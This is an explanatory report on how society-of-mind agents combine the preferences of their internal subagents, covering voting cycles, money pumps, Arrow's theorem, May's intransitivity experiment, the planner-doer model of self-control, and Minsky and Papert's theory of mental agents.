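# Society-of-mind agents and the problem of combining their subagents' preferences

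## What a society-of-mind agent is and how its preferences can form a circle

A society-of-mind agent is a single decision maker whose choices come from many internal parts, called subagents, each with its own preferences or goals. The name comes from the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, who theorized that a mind is a society of very simple agents, each about the size of one component of a computer program, according to *Examining the Society of Mind*. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have applied versions of the idea to people, animals and machines. Because such an agent has only one body, it has to combine its subagents' preferences into one before it acts. Committees and electorates face the same task, and researchers who study voting have long documented how it can go wrong.

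A small foraging animal might have three drives (hunger, safety and curiosity) and three places to spend the morning. Option A is a fruit tree on open ground, B is a berry bush beside the burrow, and C is a thicket the animal has never entered. Hunger ranks them A, B, C, because the tree has the most food and the thicket may have none. Safety ranks them B, C, A, because the bush is next to the burrow and the thicket at least gives cover. Curiosity ranks them C, A, B, from the place the animal has never entered to the one it visits every day. The animal settles each comparison between two places by a majority vote of its drives.

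| Comparison | Hunger | Safety | Curiosity | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, two to one |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, two to one |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, two to one |

Each drive ranks the options consistently, but the animal as a whole prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Wherever the animal is, two of its three drives favour somewhere else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among human voters in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) introduces its subject with the same three rankings. Three drives can rank three options without ties in 216 combinations, of which 12, or one in eighteen, produce a circle. That figure is only a rough guide to how common circles are, because real drives do not get their rankings at random.

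An agent with circular preferences can still act if it stops comparing at some point, but what it does depends on which options it compares first. If the animal compares the fruit tree with the berry bush and then the winner with the thicket, it goes to the thicket. If it starts with the berry bush and the thicket, it goes to the fruit tree, and if it starts with the thicket and the fruit tree, it goes to the berry bush. So whatever process inside the animal sets the order of comparisons also determines the outcome, even though it has no vote.

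The circle can also cost the agent money. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of which preferences are rational, describes a job candidate in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. The candidate prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A dean sells the candidate the three switches for $20 each. The candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again. Refusing to pay doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin and should be willing to give up something, however small, to get it.

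Foresight helps against this simple version. Suppose the chooser knows in advance that it will be offered trades from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A for a small charge. It can predict that it would accept the last trade, so taking the second would leave it with A minus the charge, which it ranks below C. It therefore takes the first trade, refuses the second, and keeps C without paying anything.

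A different series of offers can exploit even a chooser that looks ahead. The chooser again starts with A. The first offer is to keep A for a small charge, and accepting it ends the series. If the chooser refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. It would accept the swap for C, because it prefers C to A. Knowing this, it would accept B one step earlier, because it prefers B to C. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between B and paying to keep A, and it prefers to keep A as long as the charge is small. It pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

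The foraging animal would do the same if its drives voted at each step, provided that the loss from swapping (a little energy, say) was too small to change how any drive ranks the three places. Hunger, safety and curiosity all rank A without the loss above A with it, so a series of majority votes has brought the animal to an outcome that every drive ranks below what it already had. Some philosophers reply that a resolute agent would plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects that reply, and it has a further difficulty for a divided agent, because two of the three drives favour the swap at the last offer, so sticking to the plan requires something in the agent that can overrule the vote.

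### Preference orders, utility and aggregation rules

A preference order is a ranking of options that is transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Ties are allowed. A preference order is complete if, for every pair of options, it ranks one above the other or ranks them as tied. Preferences are incomplete if they leave some pair unranked. This differs from a tie because adding a small bonus to one of two tied options breaks the tie, whereas two unranked options can stay unranked after the bonus. Each of the animal's drives has a complete preference order. The majority's verdicts are also complete, but they are not transitive, so they are not a preference order.

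A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. No utility function fits the circle, because u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) would make u(A) greater than itself. In many uses only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. Cardinal utility also represents strength of preference, which is usually measured with gambles. Under expected utility theory, an agent values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a fair coin toss between A and C, the utility of B is exactly halfway between those of A and C.

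An aggregation rule turns the subagents' preference orders into one order for the whole agent. In symbols, it is a function f with R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ), where R₁ to Rₙ are the preference orders of the n subagents and R is the agent's. The rule has to be set before anyone knows what the subagents will prefer, so a fully general rule must return an order for every possible combination of their rankings. Counting ties, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so three subagents can have 13³ = 2,197 different combinations of rankings. Majority voting is not fully general, because it returns no order when majority preferences form a circle. "Always copy hunger" and "rank all options equally" are both fully general, so generality alone does not make a rule good.

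### Arrow's theorem

Whether a good rule exists is the question that Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, took up in 1950 on behalf of whole societies. Earlier writers had studied voting methods one at a time. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a reasonable method should meet and asked which methods meet them. In terms of subagents, the conditions are these:

- The rule gives an answer for every possible list of preference orders.
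- The answer is always a complete preference order for the whole, and never a circle.
- The whole follows a subagent's strict preference when no other subagent opposes it. This is the unanimity, or Pareto, condition. Arrow's theorem needs only a weaker form of it, in which the whole follows a strict preference that all of them share.
- How the whole ranks two options depends only on how the subagents rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
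- There is no dictator, meaning a subagent whose strict preferences always become those of the whole, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions.

Independence is the hardest of these to picture. Suppose the animal uses points instead of majorities, with three for a drive's top option, two for the middle and one for the last. In the original example A, B and C get six points each, and a three-way tie is a valid preference order. Now suppose the drives change their minds about the berry bush, so that hunger ranks B, A, C, safety ranks C, A, B, and curiosity ranks B, C, A. Hunger still prefers the tree (A) to the thicket (C), and the other two still prefer the thicket. But the totals are now seven for B, six for C and five for A. The animal as a whole has gone from a tie between A and C to a preference for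 C, only because the drives changed their minds about B.

This may not be a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have offered little justification for the independence condition over many decades. The best practical argument for it is that it helps prevent dishonest voting. Under a points system, a voter can help its favourite by falsely ranking the strongest competitor last, and proofs about misreporting systematically link this weakness to violations of independence. It is much less clear whether one drive could deceive another in this way.

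Arrow's theorem is consistent with majority voting working well on most lists of preferences, and it does not apply to a choice between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, with two options, majority voting is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to a change of vote in the direction of the change. Arrow's theorem also does not settle cases in which some combinations of preferences can never arise, or in which the members supply more than a ranking, such as grades on a shared scale.

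Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he thought adding one person's utility to another's had no meaning. Amartya Sen later showed that cardinal utilities remove the impossibility only if one member's utilities can be compared with another's. This may be the weakest point in the analogy between voting and a single mind. Two strangers have no common unit of satisfaction, but natural selection or an engineer could have put two drives in one body on the same scale. Still, the proof doesn't require the members to be people, so Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, could apply the theorem to a single reasoning system.

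### Specialists and subagents with rival goals

Many minds and machines have parts without having this problem. A learning program may contain several value functions, each estimating how good the available actions are, and switch between them or average them. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes designs of this kind, including one that trains each value function on a different sample of the program's experience. It presents these designs as a way to learn new things without losing old ones. The value functions give different estimates because they are trained on different samples, but they all estimate the same thing.

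Parts like these are specialists that share a goal, so they only need a way to decide which one to consult and how far to trust it. Voting can work very well for them. Condorcet also proved that if the members of a jury are each more likely right than wrong, and err independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. With three members who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. But this result applies only when there is a correct answer, so it doesn't apply when hunger and safety rank the fruit tree differently because they have different goals.

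A rough test of whether an agent's parts have different goals is to imagine giving every part all the relevant information. Specialists with a shared goal would then agree, while subagents with different goals would still rank the options differently. This report is about agents of the second kind, because only they must combine their parts' preferences as well as pool their knowledge.

The line can be hard to draw in practice, since a division of labour may create rivals. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2011), in *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, model the brain as an organisation in which a coordinator shares out limited resources among systems with different tasks. The systems compete for these resources, and each has private information about how much it needs. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, show mathematically that, under natural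 physiological limits, the best possible decision system can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another even though the whole system has a single purpose. Inner conflict therefore need not be a defect that evolution failed to remove.

Simulations give a more concrete reason for dividing a mind. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues built a grid world with four resources and an agent with four internal needs, whose levels fell over time. One version of the agent was a single learner, rewarded for bringing the four levels closer to their targets overall. The other had four learners, each rewarded for only one need. At every step, each learner scored the possible moves, and the agent usually took the one with the highest total score. The two versions had about the same number of adjustable parameters.

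The single learner did better the longer it spent making random moves at the start. The divided agent did as well as the best single learners, or better, with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between its learners leads it to explore, because a learner that loses the vote ends up in places it would not have chosen and learns about them. Halfway through the run, the experimenters froze one need at a level the agents had never experienced. The single learner could no longer keep the other three needs steady and showed no clear recovery, while the divided agent kept them steady. A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that divided agents also coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew.

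These experiments support dividing an agent into subagents more strongly than they support any particular way of combining the subagents' scores. The four needs had the same target and starting level, and the same formula turned each into reward, so the scores could be added without deciding how much thirst is worth how much hunger. Arrow's voters have no such common scale, and it is uncertain how many real minds do. Why might a mind be built from subagents with rival goals, and must it then choose as badly as a group can?

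## Economists find the voting paradox inside one person, 1954 to 1991

In 1954, soon after Arrow published his theorem, the economist James Buchanan objected that it treats a society as a single agent with its own preferences. Levi (1982) later took up this objection, which assumes that individuals, unlike groups, have a preference order. Also in 1954, Kenneth May published evidence that some individuals do not have one.

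### May's experiment

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported on college students who chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
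| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) recount in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that 17 of the 62 students made circular choices. All 17 preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The other 45 ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

May explained that each attribute acts like a voter. Intelligence, looks and wealth rank the partners just as hunger, safety and curiosity ranked the foraging animal's three places. A student who always picks the partner who is better on more attributes will therefore choose in the same circle.

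The number of circles is weak evidence for this, because 62 students tossing coins would have produced 15 or 16 on average. Three choices between two partners can come out in eight ways, and two of those are circles. The direction of the circles is much stronger evidence. If the 17 circles had come from coin tosses, the chance of all of them going the way majority rule predicts would have been one in 131,072.

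Slips by otherwise consistent students are harder to rule out. A student who ranked the partners by intelligence but slipped when comparing A with C would have produced the same circle. A and C are the furthest apart in intelligence, though, so a slip there should be the least likely. To explain all 17 circles, such slips would also have to be almost as common as correct comparisons. May's reading is more plausible, although the study was informal and the students were not choosing real partners.

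May concluded that utility theory cannot describe many people's economic preferences even approximately, since a utility function requires transitivity. He defined preferring A to B as being more likely to choose A when offered A and B in a fixed experimental setting. Nurmi explains in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* that nothing in this definition connects the choice between A and B with the choice between A and C. Whether the choices form an order is therefore an empirical question.

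Later experiments found circles in choices about money. Suppose three gambles depend on the same three equally likely events. Gamble A pays $100, $200 or $300, B pays $300, $100 or $200, and C pays $200, $300 or $100. All three offer the same chances of the same prizes, but A pays more than B in two of the three events, B pays more than C in two, and C pays more than A in two. If the events are treated as voters, the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce such circles and found that a circle can be the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations based on random error.

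A stricter voting rule does not always prevent circular preferences like those of May's students. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who compares options on twelve equally important attributes and prefers one option to another if it is better on at least eleven. With twelve options, this person's preferences can still form a circle.

Ranking the attributes by importance can fail as well. In an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, an employer choosing between two candidates hires the one with the higher IQ score, unless the scores are less than three points apart, in which case the employer hires the one with more experience. Suppose three candidates have scores of 115, 117 and 119, and seven, three and zero years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because the third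 scored four points higher. Tversky picked out people who seemed to choose in this way and correctly predicted the circles in their preferences.

People can avoid circular choices by comparing how much each attribute matters, a possibility May's explanation leaves aside. The descriptions of the partners contain more than rankings. A student might decide that the gap between poor and well off matters more than the gap between well off and rich, but majority rule doesn't use that information. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people can make such trade-offs and are more inclined to once they notice that they are going in a circle. They suggest that a person's real preferences may be orderly even when a convenient shortcut produces circular choices, but admit that they have no way to find out what someone prefers independently of what that person chooses.

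### Arrow's conditions as traits of character

Goethe's Faust laments that two souls live in his breast. Otto von Bismarck replied that he had "a whole squabbling crowd" that behaved as in a republic (quoted in Vienneau 2009). In their 1986 chapter *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*, the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause replaced Arrow's voters with one person's points of view. Someone choosing a job might rank the options differently as a parent, as a professional and as a member of a church.

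If Arrow's conditions apply to such a person, they must violate at least one, and each violation produces a different sort of character. A single-minded person has a dictator, meaning that one point of view, such as the professional's, always wins. A vacillating person follows the majority of views and sometimes has circular preferences. An indecisive person prefers one job to another only when no point of view ranks it lower, and leaves the remaining pairs unranked. Someone who scores the jobs by points may reverse their ranking of two jobs because, as a parent, they now rank a third job differently. A self-defeating person prefers a job that every point of view ranks lower. Some people's points of view never conflict in the ways that cause these problems, and those people can meet the other conditions.

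The traits describe how a person chooses and need not describe their whole life. Under this scheme, the 21 students who ranked partners by intelligence look single-minded, but they might have weighed several things and happened to arrive at the same order.

Incomplete preferences can also come from points of view that have parts of their own. Nurmi describes someone who must nominate one of two applicants, A and B, for a professorship. Three advisers each say which applicant is better at research, at teaching and at fundraising.

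| Adviser | Research | Teaching | Funding | Adviser's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | A | A |
| Second | A | A | B | A |
| Third | B | B | B | B |
| Majority on each merit | A | B | B | |

Two of the three advisers favour A overall, but B is ahead on two of the three merits. Nurmi concludes that a person who treats all advisers and all merits equally neither prefers one applicant nor is indifferent between them. Counting all nine verdicts together would put B ahead by five to four, but that is a third procedure and needs its own justification. Majority voting can therefore give conflicting results even between two options, if the votes themselves come from smaller votes.

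Arrow's theorem requires a rule that covers every combination of rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Hurley objected in 1985 to applying the theorem to one person's values. She argued that a moral criterion such as kindness can rank a given set of actions in only one way, so a person's rule doesn't have to cover any other ranking by that criterion.

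Hurley's reply is stronger for criteria than for subagents. Ranking May's partners by intelligence gives the same order every day, but an animal's hunger ranks the fruit tree differently before and after a meal, so an animal's rule does have to deal with changing rankings. Even if the theorem did not apply to fixed criteria, majority rule could still produce a circle, because one unlucky combination of rankings is enough. A person who goes on choosing for years will also meet new sets of options, and the same criteria may rank them in many different combinations.

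### Whether individuals are more coherent than groups

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common view that individual choice raises fewer theoretical problems than collective choice. One reason often given for this view is that a person's choices accurately reflect what the person prefers or values. Another comes from expected utility theory. If someone's choices among gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms, that person can be described as maximizing expected utility. The choices then determine a utility scale except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature scales. In principle, economists can therefore use these choices to measure an individual's values.

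The second ground is weaker than it sounds, because the method works only if a person's choices satisfy its axioms. Transitivity is one of them, so the method gives no scale for the 17 students whose choices were circular. It can measure the preferences of a coherent person, but it gives no reason to expect that people are coherent. A group whose decisions satisfied the same axioms would have a utility scale too. Even when the method works, the scale describes the whole person and doesn't show how strongly each part of the person felt. Later theorems address what choices can reveal about inner selves.

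The first ground is hard to apply to ordinary choices. In Bar-Hillel and Margalit's example, Jane goes to one cinema instead of another, perhaps because of the film, the building or the starting time, or because she is wrong about which film is showing where. They still think it makes sense to speak of what Jane really prefers, but they think societies can hardly be said to have preferences at all. If they are right, this is a real difference between people and societies, but their evidence is intuition and introspection.

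Other arguments appeal to the nature of persons. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas held that individuals have a coherence over time, a political independence and an indivisibility that groups lack. *Whose Rights?* disputes this and argues that Arrow's theorem applies as reasonably to individuals as to groups. The claim about coherence over time is doubtful, since people often make plans and abandon them when temptation is near.

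Indivisibility is more promising, because a person has one body and has to do something with it. Sharing a body may give the parts a reason to settle their differences, since none of them can leave and they all live with the result. But having to act doesn't produce a preference order. A parliament, too, can adopt only one budget, and a stalled committee can act by tossing a coin.

People also have more power over their parts than most groups have over their members, so they have better means of becoming coherent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that someone who is often swayed by regret might train themselves to feel it less. It would be much more objectionable for an electorate to try to retrain its dissenters. But an individual's methods may have drawbacks and may not work.

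### One planner and many doers

Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler modeled those costs formally in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), a working paper whose published version appeared in 1981. They treat a person as an organization with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers but doesn't control spending directly. Shefrin (2025) describes the 1981 paper as the first formal economic model of this two-system kind.

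The doer in period t spends c_t and gets satisfaction Z_t(c_t), which always rises with spending, but by less and less. The planner ranks whole plans by V(Z₁, …, Z_T), and total spending c₁ + … + c_T cannot exceed lifetime income Y. Suppose Y is 30, there are three periods with identical doers, and the planner adds up their satisfaction. The planner wants each doer to spend 10. If the first doer can borrow against future income, it spends all 30 and leaves nothing for the others.

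The planner has two ways to prevent this. One is to change what the doer wants, for instance by making it feel guilty about spending. Enough guilt will make the doer stop before the money runs out, but in the model guilt also reduces the doer's enjoyment of everything it does spend. The planner therefore adds guilt only until the loss to the present doer, as the planner values it, equals the gain to later doers.

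The other way is to impose rules, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays out a fixed amount each period. An externally enforced rule leaves the doer's enjoyment intact, but enforcement may be expensive and the rule may not allow for legitimate exceptions. Shefrin and Thaler use this idea to explain why Christmas clubs, a type of savings scheme, were popular even though they paid no interest for many years. Restricting one's own choices may make one better off if it restrains a doer, although standard theory implies that it can't.

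They compare the planner to a bank owner who hires someone to approve loans. The owner used to interview applicants as well as score their written forms, because interviews gave useful information. The employee is just as skilled, but doesn't keep the profits and may become careless or dishonest. The owner may now do better to rely on the scores alone, even though this loses what the interviews revealed. Similarly, a person may keep a rigid rule about money or food that a more unified person would not need.

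The model avoids Arrow's problem by assumption. V is in effect an aggregation rule that uses a numerical measure of each doer's satisfaction, so the planner can weigh one doer's loss against another's gain. The remaining difficulty is getting the doers to carry out a plan. May's students had the opposite problem, since nothing stopped them from acting on their preferences once they had formed them.

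The model also assumes that the planner should be in charge. Shefrin and Thaler raise this issue with the example of a man who at three in the afternoon would rather have fish for dinner, but at dinner time would rather have meat. If he knows his preference will change, it is not obvious which he should buy. Binding his later self to fish makes sense only if his earlier preference is in some sense the right one. This is easy to accept for someone who orders too much whenever the restaurant smells good, but much harder when the earlier and later selves value different things.

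The psychiatrist George Ainslie offered an account of self-control that needs no planner. He compared self-control to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's present and expected future states of mind. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other on any one occasion, but both do better if they keep cooperating. Eating one doughnut makes no noticeable difference to a dieter's weight, so each doer has a good excuse to eat it. But if the dieter treats today's choice as a test of what they will do on every similar occasion, one doughnut puts the whole diet at risk. The cooperation lasts only as long as the dieter believes that a single lapse would end it.

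## Minsky's society of mind, 1970s to 1986

Like Ainslie's account of self-control, the theory that gave society-of-mind agents their name has no planner. Minsky developed it from the early 1970s with Seymour Papert, his colleague at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They started from their work building a robot, not from an attempt to explain divided wills. That work had convinced them that even simple tasks need many different mental processes.

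### A robot that stacked blocks

The robot used a mechanical hand and a television camera to copy structures made of children's building blocks. Getting it to work took several years and hundreds of small programs. According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky and Papert found that no single method was good enough even for this task. For instance, the camera image alone rarely revealed a block's shape, so the robot also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

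The programs could also interfere with each other. A program that searches for a spare block may pick one that is holding up the tower. People avoid this without thinking, but Minsky remarks in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that no one knows exactly how.

AI researchers at the time usually pictured a problem-solving program as a single reasoner. Allen Newell wrote in 1962 that it should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net", like an explorer in the countryside. In Minsky and Papert's experience, a single reasoner could not manage the many small tasks involved in seeing and grasping.

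Their alternative was a mind made of many small processes, which they called agents. The theory had to explain how intelligence can come from parts that have none, because any intelligent part would itself need explaining. Minsky compares a theory that relies on such a part to a nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that secretly contained a person. Whenever one of his agents has to do something complicated, he replaces it with a group of simpler ones.

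Minsky and Papert began a book in the mid-1970s but gave it up because their ideas weren't mature enough. In the 1976 draft they wrote that no agent has significant intelligence by itself, but they also called the agents "sub-persons" and said that the conversations people have with themselves really happen. Papert turned to education, and Minsky finished the theory alone. The finished book still describes agents in both ways, so it is hard to tell whether they have preferences.

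### Agents and agencies

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower. An agent called Builder turns on three others. Begin chooses where the tower goes, Add puts a block on it, and End decides whether it is high enough. Add turns on Find, Get and Put. Find locates a block, and Get uses Move and Grasp to pick it up. The hierarchy continues down to the agents that work individual muscles.

Someone watching the child would say that Builder knows how to build towers, but Builder itself contains only a few switches that turn other agents on and off. Minsky calls Builder an agent when he means the switching process by itself, and an agency when he means everything that Builder and the agents under it accomplish together. Only agencies are plausible subagents, because a switch has no goals.

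Most of Minsky's early examples are hierarchies, in which each agent takes instructions from one superior and passes work to its subordinates. But some agents have to serve each other. The agent See may need the agent Move to push a block aside to find out whether it hides another, and Move needs See to check for obstacles.

Agents have little ability to discuss things with one another. Minsky (1977), in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, considered how their simplicity affects communication within a mind. In a later report to the US Office of Naval Research, *ONR Final Report 1988*, Minsky (1988) argued that specialized agencies use different internal languages and therefore cannot understand one another. Each has to learn to use the others for their effects, without knowing how they produce them. Managers work only with summaries from their subordinates, because the full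 details would overwhelm them. A society of mind therefore has to settle its disputes without the shared language that lets committee members state their rankings to a chair.

### How a dispute ends

The child also has an agent called Wrecker, which knocks towers down. If Wrecker becomes active when there is nothing to smash, it can put Builder to work. Later, the tower may be high enough for Wrecker while Builder is still adding blocks. The simplest policy would let Wrecker decide when building stops, since it started Builder. Minsky suggests that in a more realistic child, a higher agent called Play-with-Blocks started both.

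Play-with-Blocks has rivals of its own. It is holding off Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals, which have the same superior, Play. Meanwhile Play is holding off Eat and Sleep. Minsky assumes that conflicts tend to move up this hierarchy:

1. Builder and Wrecker disagree about whether the tower is high enough.
2. The longer they disagree, the weaker Play-with-Blocks becomes, and the less it can suppress the other kinds of play.
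3. If the dispute continues, Play weakens too.
4. Eat or Sleep, which grow stronger the longer they wait, may then take control.

Minsky's principle of noncompromise states that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. If the subordinates don't settle the conflict soon, other agents take over. For example, if a child's agents for building a tower disagree for too long about its height, an agent for eating can take over, and the child eats lunch instead.

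An agency that loses control can keep working internally, ready for its next opportunity. One side of the dispute may even get its way while control is changing hands. Smashing a tower takes only a moment, so once Play stops restraining Wrecker, Wrecker may have time to kick the tower down before bed. Minsky offers this as one explanation of why children sometimes destroy what they have built when someone calls them away. The child may smash the tower because it is quick, without having decided that smashing is better than building.

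Noncompromise removes both Builder and Wrecker from control and turns the child to something else, without settling whether the tower is high enough. Unlike a vote among Builder, Wrecker and Eat, it does not need the agents' rankings of what to do. It is crude, but it can prevent a lasting deadlock, and it works even if the agents know nothing about each other. Minsky thinks that small agents cannot know enough to negotiate, although larger agencies might. If Builder and Wrecker could negotiate, Wrecker could wait while Builder added one more block, in return for a louder crash. Both would do better than if their quarrel ended the game.

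Minsky also considers majority voting as a way for managers to summarize how a task is going. He imagines someone choosing and wrapping a present, a job that divides into smaller jobs, which divide again. If every manager has three subordinates and reports success when two of them do, then after three layers of voting the top manager can report that the whole job was fun when only eight of the 27 agents at the bottom were satisfied. With a fourth layer, 16 of 81 would be enough, which is less than a fifth. Nurmi's three advisers, whose votes on a professorship conflicted with the votes on each merit, showed the same weakness on a smaller scale.

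Adding up scores loses information in another way. Minsky points out that a sum doesn't show what each number contributed to it. Dulberg and colleagues' divided agent used this kind of total to choose its moves. The total was enough for that, but a manager who saw only the total could not tell which need had been outweighed.

### Papert's principle

Under noncompromise, a dispute passes to whichever agency happens to be strong enough to take over. Papert suggested how a mind might learn to send some disputes to a more suitable agency. His idea, which Minsky dates to the 1960s, explains an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget.

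An experimenter shows a child two identical wide jars with equal amounts of water, then pours the water from one into a tall, thin jar. A typical five-year-old says the tall jar has more water, while a typical seven-year-old says the amounts are the same. Minsky explains the difference with three agents. Tall answers "more" because the water reaches higher, Thin answers "less" because the column is narrower, and Confined answers "same" because nobody has added or removed any water.

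In the younger child, these agents have a fixed, lexicographic order of priority with Tall at the top, so each agent decides only when all those above it have no verdict. This order usually works well, since children can find out who is bigger by standing back to back, and can share a drink fairly by matching the levels in two identical glasses. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, deny that the younger child is simply fooled by appearances. The child can reliably say which jar is wider, but chooses height as the test when asked which has more.

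The older child has a new manager, Appearance, in charge of Tall and Thin. When only one of them gives an answer, Appearance uses it. When their answers conflict, Appearance gives none, and a second manager, History, gives Confined's answer. The child now gets the right answer without having learned anything new about water. This illustrates what Minsky named Papert's principle, that some of the most important steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing what one already knows. The model also fits a variant of the experiment that Minsky and Papert describe. If the experimenter pours the water behind a screen and describes what is happening, some younger children say the amounts are the same, but they may change their minds when they see the tall jar.

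The answer depends on which agents share a manager. When three agents give three different answers, the two that share a manager contradict each other and the third decides. If Tall and Confined shared a manager, Thin would decide, and the answer would be "less". Minsky therefore proposes that minds group similar agents, such as Tall and Thin, which both judge by shape.

This solution probably does not extend to rival goals. Tall, Thin and Confined are specialists answering a question that has a correct answer, so experience can show which grouping works. The foraging animal's hunger, safety and curiosity have no such answer to find. If hunger and curiosity shared a manager that decided only when they agreed, it would choose the fruit tree over the berry bush. They disagree about the other two pairs, so safety would choose the bush over the thicket and the thicket over the tree, making the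 animal's preferences circular again.

Regrouping the drives under a new manager would not help, because the result would still be majority rule. When there are only two possible answers, two drives that agree form a majority, and if they disagree, the third drive gives one answer a majority. Papert's principle is therefore a better account of how children learn to judge facts than of how anyone settles a conflict between goals.

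### Memory, suppression and the self

Two kinds of memory in Minsky's theory can prevent disputes from recurring. A K-line reactivates a particular set of agents, usually one that helped to solve an earlier problem, so a mind can use it to restore an arrangement that worked before. Censors and suppressors record the circumstances in which a method failed and block the method when similar circumstances arise. In a child whose games have often ended in a quarrel, a suppressor might keep Wrecker inactive while Builder is working. None of these mechanisms ranks the options in a new dispute.

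Minsky also denies that a central self makes the decisions, because that would only raise the question of how the self decides. He recalls getting sleepy while working on a problem and imagining that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. The thought made him angry enough to keep working, which he describes as Work using Anger to hold off Sleep.

Minsky thinks that evolution removed more direct controls because they were too dangerous. If Work could switch off Sleep, it would soon wear out the body. Shefrin and Thaler's planner also works through emotion when it makes a doer feel guilty about spending, but the planner weighs the interests of every doer. Work is only one agency among many, and Minsky's story gives no reason to think that Work was right to keep him awake.

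In this theory, the self still serves to stop people from changing too quickly. Minsky believes that slow-changing agencies, which hold people's ideals, help them carry out their most ambitious plans. The foraging animal could keep to a plan only if something overruled the vote of its drives, and agencies like these might do that. But ideals can conflict with each other as well as with passing wishes. Minsky leaves such conflicts to agencies that form early in life and does not say how they decide.

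### Whether Minsky's agents have preferences

Low-level agents such as Grasp have no preferences in any useful sense. Eat and Sleep come closer to having them, because each promotes a goal and competes with others for control. But Arrow's theorem assumes that each voter ranks every option, and Minsky never says whether Sleep would rank eating or playing higher if sleeping were ruled out.

Minsky applies the word "preference" mainly to whole people. He writes that preferences are "the end products of so many negotiations among our agencies", and that liking something serves to shut off the alternatives. On this view, a person's strong preference for physics over biology may reflect only how thoroughly one agency has suppressed the others. A person's stated preferences may therefore not fairly summarize what their parts want.

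Minsky's agencies have strengths, which Arrow deliberately excluded. Eat and Play are in effect on a common scale, since the stronger one takes control, and Sen showed that comparable utilities can remove Arrow's impossibility. But these strengths are probably not utilities. Play weakens when its subordinates conflict, even if playing is as valuable to the child as before, so its strength is a better measure of its power to take control than of how much playing matters to the child.

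Minsky did not give the agents rankings, but adding them allows noncompromise to be compared with Arrow's conditions. In the table below, the child can build, smash or eat, and Eat is strong enough to take over if the other two agents conflict for long.

| Case | Builder's ranking | Wrecker's ranking | Eat's ranking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecker favours a taller tower first | build, smash, eat | build, smash, eat | eat, build, smash | The child builds |
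| Wrecker favours smashing now | build, smash, eat | smash, build, eat | eat, build, smash | The child eats |

In both cases, Builder and Wrecker rank building above eating, and Eat ranks eating above building. Yet the child builds in one case and eats in the other, only because Wrecker ranks building and smashing differently. If the outcome shows what the child ranks highest, noncompromise violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

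It also fails to produce a complete preference order, because it puts one agency in control and leaves the remaining options unranked. It does better on Arrow's other conditions. The agency that takes over pursues its own favourite, so in this example the child never does something that every agent ranks below another available option. No agency is a dictator, because any of them can lose control to another.

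An animal that only needs to decide what to do next may manage without a complete order. Planning is harder without one, because a mind that has not ranked eating and smashing cannot tell which to prepare for. The violation of independence creates a different problem. Eat gains control sooner if Builder and Wrecker conflict, so it would benefit from causing conflict between them, without having to misreport a ranking as a dishonest voter does. Minsky's agents are too simple to plan this, though a learning process might reinforce it by accident.

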